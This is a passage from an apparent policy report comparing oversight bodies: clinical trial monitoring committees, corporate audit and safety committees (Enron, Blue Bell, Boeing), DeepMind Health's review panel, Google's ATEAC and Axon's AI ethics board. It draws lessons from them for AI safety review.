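A stopping boundary usually covers one outcome, but a committee has to consider everything that happens to the patients. A trial's results might cross the boundary for benefit just as a serious side effect appears. The FDA therefore expects sponsors to let committees use their own judgement when results cross a boundary.

In the 1990s, the CARET trial tested whether beta-carotene and retinol could prevent lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers. DeMets and colleagues report that the treated group had a 28% higher risk of lung cancer and a 17% higher risk of death. These results did not meet the trial's stopping criteria, but the monitoring committee recommended stopping the treatment, and the trial ended 21 months early. A large Finnish trial of beta-carotene had recently found a similar increase in lung cancer, and the two results together were much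 more convincing than either alone.

A board can also decide to continue a trial that has crossed a stopping boundary. In a trial of hormone therapy for women with heart disease, blood clots crossed the boundary for a secondary outcome. According to *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, the board advised the investigators to warn every participant, change the protocol to reduce the risk and publish the data on clots. The trial went on, and an early excess of heart disease in the hormone group had disappeared by the end.

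A written boundary offers some protection against a committee that wants a particular result, even if members can ignore it whenever they have a reason, because it makes a departure visible, at least to people who can see the charter. The British template also asks members to record why they disregarded a guideline. CARET's committee had a reason that other scientists could check. Members have less freedom to stop early for benefit than for harm, because stopping for benefit before *z* reaches the boundary increases the risk of falsely declaring a drug effective, which stopping for harm does not. The FDA warns that results from a trial stopped this way for benefit may be hard to interpret.

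### What AI safety review lacks

AI companies could fairly easily have reviewers agree on their criteria before they see a model's test results. The statistical part is much harder to copy because AI safety review has no defined endpoint, such as the deaths a monitoring committee can count. Reviewers have to rely on tests that may or may not predict harm after release, and the heart trial shows how badly such a substitute can mislead. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a board that had agreed in advance to judge them by that measure would have been following its charter even as patients died.

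A monitoring committee also decides only whether one trial should continue, perhaps with changes. An AI review body may have to consider training, internal use, public release and sales to particular customers, each with different risks. The model often changes between reviews. The calculation for five looks applies only when each look adds data about the same treatment, so it would not cover five tests of five versions of a model.

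Drug trials also have an outside regulator. The FDA can ask for the charter and the stopping plan in advance, and the sponsor needs its approval to sell the drug. A sponsor that changed its stopping rule during the trial would risk undermining the evidence it needed for approval. Governments have begun to impose duties on AI developers, but an AI company's review body usually has no regulator that checks the review criteria beforehand and then judges the product on the results. If the company loosens those criteria shortly before a launch, the reviewers may be the only people who can object.

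## Corporate boards: audit and safety committees

Most companies listed on an American stock exchange must have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and the outside firm that audits them. As directors of the company they review, the members are much closer to their host than the outside doctors on a trial monitoring committee are to theirs. But Congress and the exchanges set much of the committee's mandate, and the company can't opt out.

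### What Congress and the exchanges require

An audit committee's main duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The committee itself must hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. It must give employees a confidential way to report accounting concerns, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Congress has thus given audit committees a budget, which Schuett and colleagues pointed out an AI ethics board can't grant itself.

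The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also requires the audit committee to have a written charter. Under the rule text published by the SEC, the federal securities regulator, the charter must state the committee's purpose, which must include helping the board oversee the integrity of the financial statements. Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, requires a charter too. According to EY's *Explore the digital audit committee guide*, a company must tell its shareholders whether the committee has one.

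Some members join after the charter is in place. When a parent company spins off a business and lists it in New York, the new company needs only one audit committee member on the first day, a second within 90 days and a third within a year. The later members may find little to dispute in the charter, since much of the text can come from a template. The law firm Wachtell Lipton publishes model charters for NYSE and Nasdaq companies, along with a checklist of duties and a self-evaluation form, though it urges companies to adapt them.

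Audit committees also have detailed criteria from national accounting standards, which govern how a company reports its revenue and debts. Few other review bodies start with so much of their mandate set by people outside the organization they review.

### Whether a charter changes what members do

The energy company Enron had an audit committee with formal duties and a well-qualified chair, Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. Enron was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which already required audit committees to have written charters before Sarbanes-Oxley. When Enron's board let the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that did business with the company, it also told the audit committee to review those deals every year.

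Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A committee of its own board, led by the law school dean William Powers, investigated and concluded that the audit committee had reviewed deals only in a cursory way. Managers had also withheld important facts, so more careful reviews might not have caught everything. But in 1999 the company's auditor had told the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting carried a high risk, and the members did not press the point. They had enough expertise and a written duty to review deals, but such a duty doesn't specify how thorough a review must be.

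Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly because of Enron. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members about six areas of their work under the Act. They compared the answers with two theories. In agency theory, committees exist to watch managers for shareholders, so members should do real monitoring. In institutional theory, companies adopt committees largely to look legitimate, so much of what the committees do should be ceremonial.

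The researchers found both effective monitoring and ceremony in all six areas. Many members tried to monitor effectively and avoided joining committees that existed for show, but some of the work they described was ceremonial. Few directors would want to call their own work ceremonial, so their accounts of ceremony are probably more reliable than their accounts of diligence.

Members who joined before the Act also gave different answers from those who joined after it. The Act may have changed how members behaved or who agreed to serve, and interviews can't separate the two effects. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, a later study of how committees check the safeguards behind a company's accounts, also found that oversight was partly substantive and partly ceremonial. Controls over revenue were among the areas where committees spent the least time.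 Members with internal audit experience tended to do more oversight, but certified accountants tended to do less, a result odd enough to need replication before anyone relies on it.

This research shows that committees with very similar written duties can differ a lot in how seriously they take those duties. None of it compares listed companies that have charters with similar ones that don't, because the exchanges require all listed companies to have one.

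### The duty to oversee central risks

The stock exchanges do not require a safety committee. Directors' duty to oversee safety comes mostly from court decisions in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. The duty is named after a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Strine (2019), then chief justice, explained it for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

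Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps the board informed about the company's central risks, and then they must monitor it. They can breach this duty in two ways:

1. They set up no reporting system at all.
2. They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of problems that need their attention.

A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Delaware judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. In an earlier case, a bank had paid $50 million because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering, but the shareholders lost since the directors had set up a compliance programme. Strine stressed that the court was examining only whether the directors had tried to create a system, not how well it worked.

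The Caremark duty therefore determines a very small part of a mandate. Someone on the board must receive reports about the main danger, but the directors can decide almost everything else.

### What Blue Bell's directors did not hear

Blue Bell Creameries makes little besides ice cream. In early 2015, listeria bacteria in its products made eight people ill, and three of them died. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, used his legal right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes, and his lawyers compared them with what managers had known.

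| Date | What managers had learned | What the board's minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory had twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and counts of other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state environmental regulator |
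| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, with ten over the whole year | A sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | Regulators were looking into the recall |

The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors heard only the good news. A month after the first recall, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his team.

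The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants and that managers regularly told the board about operations. A lower court accepted much of this and dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in June 2019. Strine wrote that managers will touch on operations at nearly any board meeting, so if that were enough to satisfy the Caremark duty, the duty would be "a chimera". The regulators' requirements were mostly aimed at managers and didn't show that the board was monitoring anything.

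The ruling let the case go forward but did not establish that the directors were liable, because the court had to draw reasonable inferences in Marchand's favour at that stage. The parties later settled.

The court also had to decide whether the board could fairly judge its own managers. Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must usually ask the board first, unless too many directors are too close to the people they would be suing. The answer depended on one director, W. J. Rankin. He had spent 28 years at Blue Bell, starting as an assistant to the chief executive's father, and the family had led a campaign to name a college building after him. The lower court had considered him independent because he once voted against letting the chief executive also remain chairman. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that it is much harder to sue a friend than to vote against him.

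That reasoning applies to review bodies generally. A member who occasionally votes against the host may still be unable to do so on the most important decisions.

### Boeing before and after the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claims proceed. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) describes the directors' alleged failure to monitor "mission critical" airplane safety risks.

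Boeing was a much larger and more sophisticated company than Blue Bell, but the gaps were similar. No board committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety. The audit committee had a charter, but that did not help because the committee dealt mainly with financial risk and was not looking for safety problems. Managers decided what to tell the board about safety, and the board had no regular schedule for discussing it. The judge also found it reasonable to infer that the directors had ignored a warning when they treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

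The directors settled before trial, and their insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million. The shareholders' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser called it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark case in a Delaware court. The agreement wasn't expected to include any admission of wrongdoing, according to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*. Because insurers were paying, the settlement put little direct pressure on the directors.

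The other terms required Boeing to appoint another director with aviation or safety experience within a year and keep at least three such directors, as Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* reported. Boeing also had to require in its bylaws that the chair be independent, and create a five-year post for an ombudsperson to whom employees could take safety concerns. The rule about three directors still appears in Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles*.

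Boeing's board set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to examine how the company designed and built aircraft. It created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August, two years before the ruling, so the committee was not a result of the lawsuit. The directors had therefore studied one terrible case before they settled the committee's mandate, and its members have worked under a written charter ever since.

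The current version, Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), fills most of the gaps the judge identified. The chief engineer and the chief safety officer must make sure every meeting covers significant safety events since the previous one. Senior safety and quality staff can speak to the members privately. The committee can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. It must review the charter every year and propose any changes to the full board.

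The charter is much weaker on criteria. It doesn't define a significant safety event or specify when the committee should recommend stopping a production line. The committee mostly makes recommendations, and the board can remove any member from it at any time.

The mandate has also narrowed in at least one respect. Boeing's earlier charter had the committee give input on the whole annual evaluation of the chief executive and other senior officers, but the 2025 version covers only the safety portion. The new wording may just describe what members were already doing. The change isn't drift, because it is in the written charter and shareholders can see it by comparing the two versions.

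### The safety committee's record

In January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Early findings indicated that workers had not installed it properly before the plane left Boeing's factory. The safety committee was more than four years old by then. It had five independent members with experience in safety, manufacturing or risk management, and all had joined the board within the past five years.

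The investment company BlackRock voted against re-electing the committee's chair, David Joyce, that May. BlackRock's *Vote Bulletin* (2024) cites findings by two federal agencies as signs that the board fell short in overseeing quality and safety. But BlackRock supported the other members because it thought Boeing would need their expertise to fix the problems. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, opposed Joyce as well as the chair of the audit committee and the chief executive (Fortune, 2024). It thought Boeing's safety culture had not improved quickly enough.

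Joyce remained a director and a member of the safety committee after those votes, according to Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for its 2026 annual meeting. The statement also reports that Boeing delivered 600 commercial aircraft in 2025, the most since 2018, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had given the company back limited authority to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA's decision is better evidence of improvement than the deliveries because Boeing had to persuade a regulator, but neither shows what the committee contributed.

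Boeing's case shows that a company can have a detailed safety charter and experienced committee members and still send out a plane with a badly fitted panel. One manufacturing failure can't prove that the committee was useless, and nobody outside knows how many problems it caught. Caremark cases test for the lack of a reporting system. Boeing's directors had corrected that fault, but not necessarily the faults in the factory.

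### Minutes, lawsuits and paperwork

Directors have legal duties that members of an outside advisory council usually lack. Shareholders can demand records and sue if directors ignore a central danger, whereas council members whose company ignores them can only complain, resign or, at best, enforce a contract. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to inspect records, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and papers that the board received, so the contents of those documents now matter even more. Directors' legal duties are one reason to assign AI safety review to the board, as OpenAI later did with its Safety and Security Committee. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes a pledge on board committees.

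But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Blue Bell's customers and Boeing's passengers could bring claims for injury or death, but they couldn't use Caremark to make the directors oversee safety. Shareholders also tend to sue after they have lost money, so an AI company whose product harmed outsiders without hurting its business would have much less to fear from them.

A more awkward objection is that the threat of lawsuits produces paperwork instead of safety. Lawyers' advice after the two rulings gives this some support. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) told boards to make sure their "efforts and records" reflected the priority of critical risks. After the Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021)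 advised directors to document their oversight in a form they could show to shareholders, and suggested that in litigation the documentation might matter even more than the oversight itself. Since courts ask whether an oversight system exists and not whether it works, a board can protect itself quite well by forming a committee, scheduling regular meetings and keeping orderly minutes.

Fear of lawsuits may also make boards less willing to examine themselves. *The Governance Committee Process for U.S. Publicly Traded Firms*, an interview study of the committees that choose and evaluate directors, lists lawyers' heavy involvement and fear of litigation among the threats to improving a board. For example, a director's written comment that the safety committee doesn't understand the factory could help the board improve, but a shareholder's lawyer could also use it in court.

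Still, some paperwork forces people to act. If Blue Bell's board had required a quarterly food safety report, a manager would have had to tell the directors about the positive tests or deliberately leave them out. Once the tests were in the minutes, directors who did nothing would have risked the second kind of Caremark claim. That risk gives managers and lawyers a reason to keep the reports bland, so the requirement works best when it specifies which results managers must report, such as every positive listeria test.

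## Google's two disbanded panels: DeepMind Health's reviewers and the 2019 advisory council

Company directors can be sued for ignoring a central danger, and stock exchange rules specify what an audit committee's charter must contain. Between November 2018 and April 2019, Google ended two review bodies that had no such backing. One was the panel of outside reviewers for the health division of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. The other was an advisory council on AI, which Google announced in March 2019 and closed before its first meeting. DeepMind let its reviewers work out most of their own mandate, while Google settled much of the council's before the members had met.

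### An open brief and a small budget

DeepMind Health's first product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with signs of acute kidney injury, or sudden kidney damage. In late 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, recruited nine unpaid outsiders, including the former MP Julian Huppert, to scrutinise the division. The others elected Huppert as chair.

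DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", but the dates don't clearly support that. The panel's reports say that DeepMind announced the panel together with the health division in February 2016, while the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, dates the invitations to June. In April, between those dates, New Scientist had criticised the transfer of patient records.

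The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel found itself "establishing rules very quickly" because it had no model to copy. Like the members of Axon's AI ethics board, the reviewers dealt with some procedures early, such as electing a chair and declaring their outside interests, but they had no written criteria for judging the company.

DeepMind Health's reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, though Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some convincing. They could speak to journalists whenever they liked and choose what to investigate. They also had £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and could hire without DeepMind's approval. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive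 data "should follow suit".

But the reviewers couldn't make DeepMind do anything, and the company was free to close the panel. Suleyman had picked them himself, for one-year terms. He wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and that he had known none of them beforehand. By the members' account, none had worked with him and many had not met him. They called the selection method "ad hoc" and asked for a better one.

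The DeepMind Health reviewers also had limited control over their budget. They overspent it by £9,315 in the first year, when their costs came to £59,315. DeepMind agreed to cover the excess, but a company that disliked their findings could have refused.

### What the reviewers chose to investigate

DeepMind Health's reviewers picked five topics for their first year: law and data governance, security, clinical value, public involvement, and the wider consequences of the technology. They considered the Royal Free records the most important issue. A charter written in early 2016 might not have mentioned the records, because the press had not yet covered the issue.

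They hired Peter Wainman, a technology lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve, and asked him four things:

- whether DeepMind was a data controller, which decides how to use the records, or only a data processor, which follows the controller's instructions
- whether it had broken data protection law
- whether it had breached patients' confidence
- whether it had blacked out too much in its published contracts

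In his opinion, DeepMind had acted only as a data processor for the hospital, and he found no evidence that it had breached its contracts or patients' confidence. The panel concluded that any remaining legal problem was the Royal Free's, and that the panel had no role in reviewing the hospital.

The panel published this in July 2017, the same week the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over the records. The panel later pointed out that the ruling was consistent with Wainman's opinion, because it was about the hospital. The panel's finding favoured its host, but it is poor evidence of capture because the reviewers had bought independent advice and the regulator broadly agreed with that advice.

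The finding was narrow, though. The reviewers had written that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google, and that DeepMind should meet higher standards than others, but they had not said what those standards were. They relied on the law for their most important question, and their only formal criticism was that the original agreement with the hospital lacked clarity. DeepMind criticised itself more severely that week, admitting that it should have publicised the work in 2015 and had not done enough to make patients aware of it. If the reviewers had already agreed on a principle about telling patients, they could have made that criticism themselves.

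The rest of the panel's first-year work was more practical. A security firm spent two weeks testing DeepMind's systems and found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Doctors recommended by the medical royal colleges liked the tools but thought the company had not always appreciated how hard the tools would be to introduce. Another consultancy noticed that clinicians couldn't use the app's touchscreen in surgical gloves. The panel published these experts' reports alongside its own, so readers could check its conclusions against them.

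Although the reviewers had good access, Quartz reported that they didn't seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. Streams itself used no AI at the time.

The company's reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), accepted most of the recommendations. DeepMind promised to publish all its future NHS contracts and to fix the security weaknesses. It also thought it was "the right time" to agree written terms of reference for the panel, and set a target date of October 2017, about 20 months after the division's launch.

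A year later, the reviewers could point to some results. DeepMind had published its agreement with one more hospital trust, in Yeovil, and had set up a group of patients and carers to advise it. The panel said public engagement had changed most, though it criticised the group's lack of diversity and the use of shop vouchers to pay its members, which it thought was hardest on the poorest. The panel couldn't compel DeepMind to act, but the company wanted public trust and so had reasons to listen.

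### Twelve principles after two years

The reviewers wrote their criteria for the second annual report, in June 2018, separately from DeepMind and after what they described as extensive discussion. They meant the principles to suit any healthcare technology company.

Six of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's 12 principles are mainly about patients and products. The company should make sure the people and hospitals who supply data benefit from it, involve patients and staff, design products for safety, share evidence of whether they work, protect privacy and keep data secure. The other six are about how the company behaves as a business. It should encourage competition, avoid excessive profits from the public sector, be open about its contracts, obey the spirit as well as the letter of the law (including on tax), treat its employees well, and let them raise concerns without fear.

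The best argument in the panel's record for letting members write the criteria is that theirs covered the company's profits and tax, which a company drafting its own reviewers' charter would probably have left out. The members had spent two years hearing why people distrusted the company, and questions about money and Google came up repeatedly.

Some of the principles are much easier to apply than others. An outsider can check whether a company pays the living wage or uses open interfaces that let other firms' software connect to its own. It is much harder to say when profits become "excessive", or whether a hospital has benefited "appropriately" from its data.

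The reviewers also knew DeepMind's record when they chose their tests. In 2017 they had praised its use of an open data standard, and in 2018 they made open systems part of the principle on competition, so the company already met that part. This was less of a problem for the principle on profits, because DeepMind had not yet settled how it would make money. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants avoided the problem by choosing criteria before they knew whom the criteria would help.

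DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by the principles, and the panel intended to go through all 12 every year. The company had already written a response to each for the 2018 report. On profits, for example, it said it would charge hospitals a "fair fee" and tie payments to better results where possible. The panel's own chapters that year covered ten of the principles but left out employment practices and staff's freedom to raise concerns, so readers had only the company's own account of those two.

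The panel and the company also agreed on new rules for the panel itself:

| Matter | First year | Agreed by June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Suleyman chose them | The chair and a DeepMind representative nominate, and DeepMind's head of applied AI decides |
| Term | One year | One year, with a suggested total of up to three |
| Pay | None | £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS |
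| Publishing | Whenever members wished | Five working days' notice to DeepMind for anything outside the annual report |

The members had asked for pay and a clearer appointment process. DeepMind asked for five days' notice so that it could respond before publication. The members had more freedom to publish when there were hardly any rules than after they negotiated some, although the notice period gave DeepMind no veto and many companies would have wanted more. The members had also gained only a share in nominating their successors. The panel's second report doesn't mention the written terms of reference that DeepMind had promised for the previous October.

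### The move to Google

In their second report, the reviewers also asked what would stop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from ordering DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could drop the commitments of the old one. They urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and DeepMind, and to find ways to make its promises reliable even where they weren't legally binding.

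One of those promises was already causing confusion. DeepMind's website stated that health data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast screening project was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers thought the service was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what it meant by "connected".

In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), the company promised to develop the business model and look for ways to clarify the legal position. It pointed out that hospitals kept full control of their data under their contracts. It did not address the request for a firmer separation from Alphabet or mention the 12 principles.

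Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division based in California. A Financial Times article reprinted by BIIA reported that the panel would close. A company spokesperson said the panel had overseen "a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. Three new members had joined the panel that year. Around the same time, according to Fortune (2019), Google shelved the DeepMind Health name and removed Suleyman, who had created the panel, from the day-to-day running of the unit.

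Disagreements may also have contributed to the closure. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google had discussed restructuring the panel in 2018 before apparently deciding to end it.

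The worry about independence is clear from the second report, and the panel's recommendations were never binding. The complaint about access is more surprising, because the reviewers had described their access as "almost unfettered" in 2017 and "broad" in 2018, and neither report contains a complaint about it. They may have kept the problem private, or it may have started after June 2018. According to Engadget, the panel was due to publish a final report on its lessons, but its two annual reports remain the main public record of its work.

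Huppert, who had just stepped down as chair, told the Financial Times he was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously because it stayed under the hospitals' strict control. Julia Powles, a legal scholar and long-standing critic of the Royal Free deal, said that DeepMind's promise to keep health data away from Google was worthless "without a contractual back-up". The two statements are compatible. Huppert was relying on the hospitals' contracts, which still restricted the use of data after the move, but no contract backed the company's other promises.

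The panel closed before it could hold DeepMind to the principles for a full year. Medical Device Network reported that, after the transfer was completed, Google had announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing its NHS contracts. DeepMind had agreed in 2017 to the panel's request to make publishing them a firm policy.

### The council's members and its mandate

Google named the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in late March 2019. They included a philosopher, a former American diplomat, the head of a company that worked with drones, and several academics who studied AI or privacy. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) set out a plan for four meetings that year, starting in April, and a published summary of the discussions. The council would consider hard questions arising under Google's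 AI Principles, a set of commitments from June 2018.

Google's accompanying document (2019) has one paragraph on the council's purpose, followed by the members' biographies. Google had set the membership, the schedule and the first task but left several other parts of the mandate undefined.

| Part of the mandate | DeepMind Health's panel | Google's 2019 council |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Scrutinise the health division | Offer diverse perspectives on hard questions |
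| Scope | Chosen by the members | AI at Google, with the first topic chosen by the company |
| Powers | Publish, and commission outside experts | None stated |
| Access to information | Broad | None stated |
| Criteria | 12 principles, written after two years | Google's own AI Principles |
| Reporting | Annual report by the members | Summary to be published by Google |
| Rules for ending | None | Service for 2019, with no rule on early closure |

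The public argument was mostly about one member, Kay Coles James, who was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Critics objected to her views on transgender people, immigration and the environment, and nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her. On 4 April, Google ended the whole council, saying that "in the current environment" it couldn't work as the company had wanted.

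MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of a dozen experts, some of whom also criticised the council's membership. Jake Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society thought Google had wrongly given diversity of opinion more weight than the harm to people James opposed. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, complained that the council had only one professional ethicist. Ellen Pao, who founded a group that promotes diversity in technology companies, said Google should have told all the members whom they would be working with.

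Other objections would have applied whoever the members were. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to spell out an ethics board's responsibilities so that the public could judge whether the board was more than a rubber stamp. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted the body to have authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers changed constantly. Evan Selinger, another philosopher, reported a common complaint that the AI Principles were flexible enough for Google to interpret them without giving up any long-term growth. If that was right, the council's criteria were weak even though Google had written them in advance.

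Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and member of the council, answered many of these critics in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. She wrote that they had mistaken the council for an ethics board. Google wanted outsiders who knew things its own staff didn't, and had never meant to give them control over the company. The council's first job would have been to "stress test" a face recognition policy that Google had written internally. Members planned to spend a full day on it, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them.

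After the closure, she asked people at Google how they had chosen the members. They said they had looked for outside knowledge, varied backgrounds, and people who would criticise the company forcefully but could also listen and change their minds. She thought the group would have tested the policy well, and that closing it left everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged people its opponents wanted to protect.

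Her defence is persuasive on the face recognition policy. Google had a specific document and a question that outsiders could usefully answer, and an advisory body doesn't need a veto to find flaws in a draft. Her defence is much less persuasive on accountability. The public announcement listed facial recognition as a topic but didn't mention that the council would examine a draft policy. Google could have ignored the members' advice, and the public would have had to rely on the company's summary of it.

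### Whether a charter would have saved either body

No rule made it difficult for Google to close either body whenever it chose. The timing of their mandates matters more to what they could do while they existed than to how easily Google could close them. The council offers almost no evidence about this because it never met.

Defining the council's powers in more detail would probably not have saved it. The petitioners objected to views James already held when Google appointed her, and would have objected just as strongly if the council had a veto. Published selection criteria might have made more difference. Gregory wanted a framework based on international human rights law, which he thought should rule out anyone with a record of discrimination, while Google wanted a broad range of opinion. If Google had announced that aim before choosing members, employees could have argued about it first,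 and Google could have changed it without dismissing anyone.

The DeepMind panel might have benefited from an earlier charter. In 2016 the company badly needed public trust and had few hospital partners, so the reviewers were in a good position to ask for a notice period before closure or a guaranteed final assessment. They had no reason to think of this at first, and they didn't press for protection against the owner until their second report, when DeepMind had already signed up several more hospitals.

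A charter agreed with DeepMind alone would still have been fairly weak, because Google owned DeepMind and could have had the charter changed. The hospitals could have offered better protection by making outside review a condition of their contracts. Schuett and colleagues' warning about external boards would apply here too, since a company that broke this condition would face only contractual liability. A hospital would also have had to be willing to enforce the condition, and if its nurses relied on Streams every day, it would have been reluctant to cancel the app over the closure of a review panel.

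## Axon's AI ethics board: operating rules written at the first meeting

The members of Axon's ethics board got promises from the company at their first meeting, while DeepMind Health's reviewers had worked for two years before they pressed their host for firmer ones. Axon makes the Taser, an electric shock weapon that 94% of American police agencies use, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. It set up the board in April 2018 to advise it on AI and other police technology.

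On the day of the board's first meeting, Axon (2018) announced that the members would set guidelines for developing AI, but the rules they wrote mainly covered what Axon had to tell them. Over the following year, they worked out how to judge products while discussing particular ones.

### Six promises from the company

The members called these rules operating principles and framed them as commitments from Axon. They appear in the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). In summary, Axon promised to:

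1. give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons of any AI application or police technology with substantial ethical risks, and discuss products that raise ethical concerns before launching them
2. build tools that let people oversee how police use its technology, and keep the board informed about them
3. explain the logic of its algorithms, how people might misuse them and what it was doing to prevent that
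4. describe the data it used to train each model, and what it had done about possible biases
5. list every input that an algorithm uses when it runs
6. tell the board how it protects privacy and keeps data secure

Employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team or to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. Either would raise the matter with Axon's leadership.

Axon had already decided that the board would advise the company and have no authority to approve or block a product. Axon also picked the initial members and paid each of them $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

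The board described the principles as separate from any values its members might bring, and the principles contain no criteria. Leaving criteria out at a first meeting was sensible, since writing them takes much more foresight than writing rules about access.

### A framework that took a year

The board's criteria came out of what it called "many discussions". By June 2019 these had produced a framework with four steps, which the members still considered a work in progress:

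1. Describe one particular use of the technology, without settling the details of the design.
2. Assess the benefits, including how serious the problem is and how likely the technology is to solve it.
3. Assess the costs, such as misuse, more arrests for minor offences, lost privacy and racial bias.
4. Look for design features that increase the benefits and reduce the costs.

Some proposals failed at the second step because nobody could identify a meaningful benefit. But the framework set no threshold for approval. The members said it wasn't a calculator and doubted that anyone could build one for questions like these. Two people could therefore agree on every benefit and drawback and still disagree about whether Axon should go ahead.

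Face recognition on body cameras took up more of the board's time than any other product. Members considered three uses they expected to be less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Each was harder to assess than it first seemed. The benefit of identifying the driver, for example, depended on how often police take someone to the station just to confirm a name, and nobody had good figures on that.

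The board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras, and that Axon should not deploy it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It gave no verdict on the three uses. Axon accepted the advice, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns", in a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

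This is the board's best-known success, though Axon probably gave up less than it seems by accepting the advice. The company had told members that none of its staff were working on a product that used face matching, and body camera batteries couldn't support continuous face scanning through a shift. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with getting Axon to promote laws to control licence plate readers and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media sites. Withdrawing that tool was a bigger concession than deciding not to build one.

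### Briefings, secrecy and the critics outside

Axon kept its promises to provide information, but its staff spent so much of the early meetings presenting products that members had little time to discuss them with each other. In one case, members learned about a product's development only shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it.

The board's members had specified what they should receive from Axon, but not when or in what form. After two meetings they complained, and Axon started sending briefings and short videos in advance. Axon also paid the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, $20,000 to help run the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member. A trial monitoring committee avoids some of these problems because its charter usually sets the format of reports before any arrive.

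The board also found that it couldn't review everything. It received short briefings on a new Taser and two new cameras but did not deliberate about them, and chose to concentrate on AI products that Axon was considering or developing. This choice doesn't count as drift because the board explained it publicly, but it was the opposite of what some outsiders had wanted.

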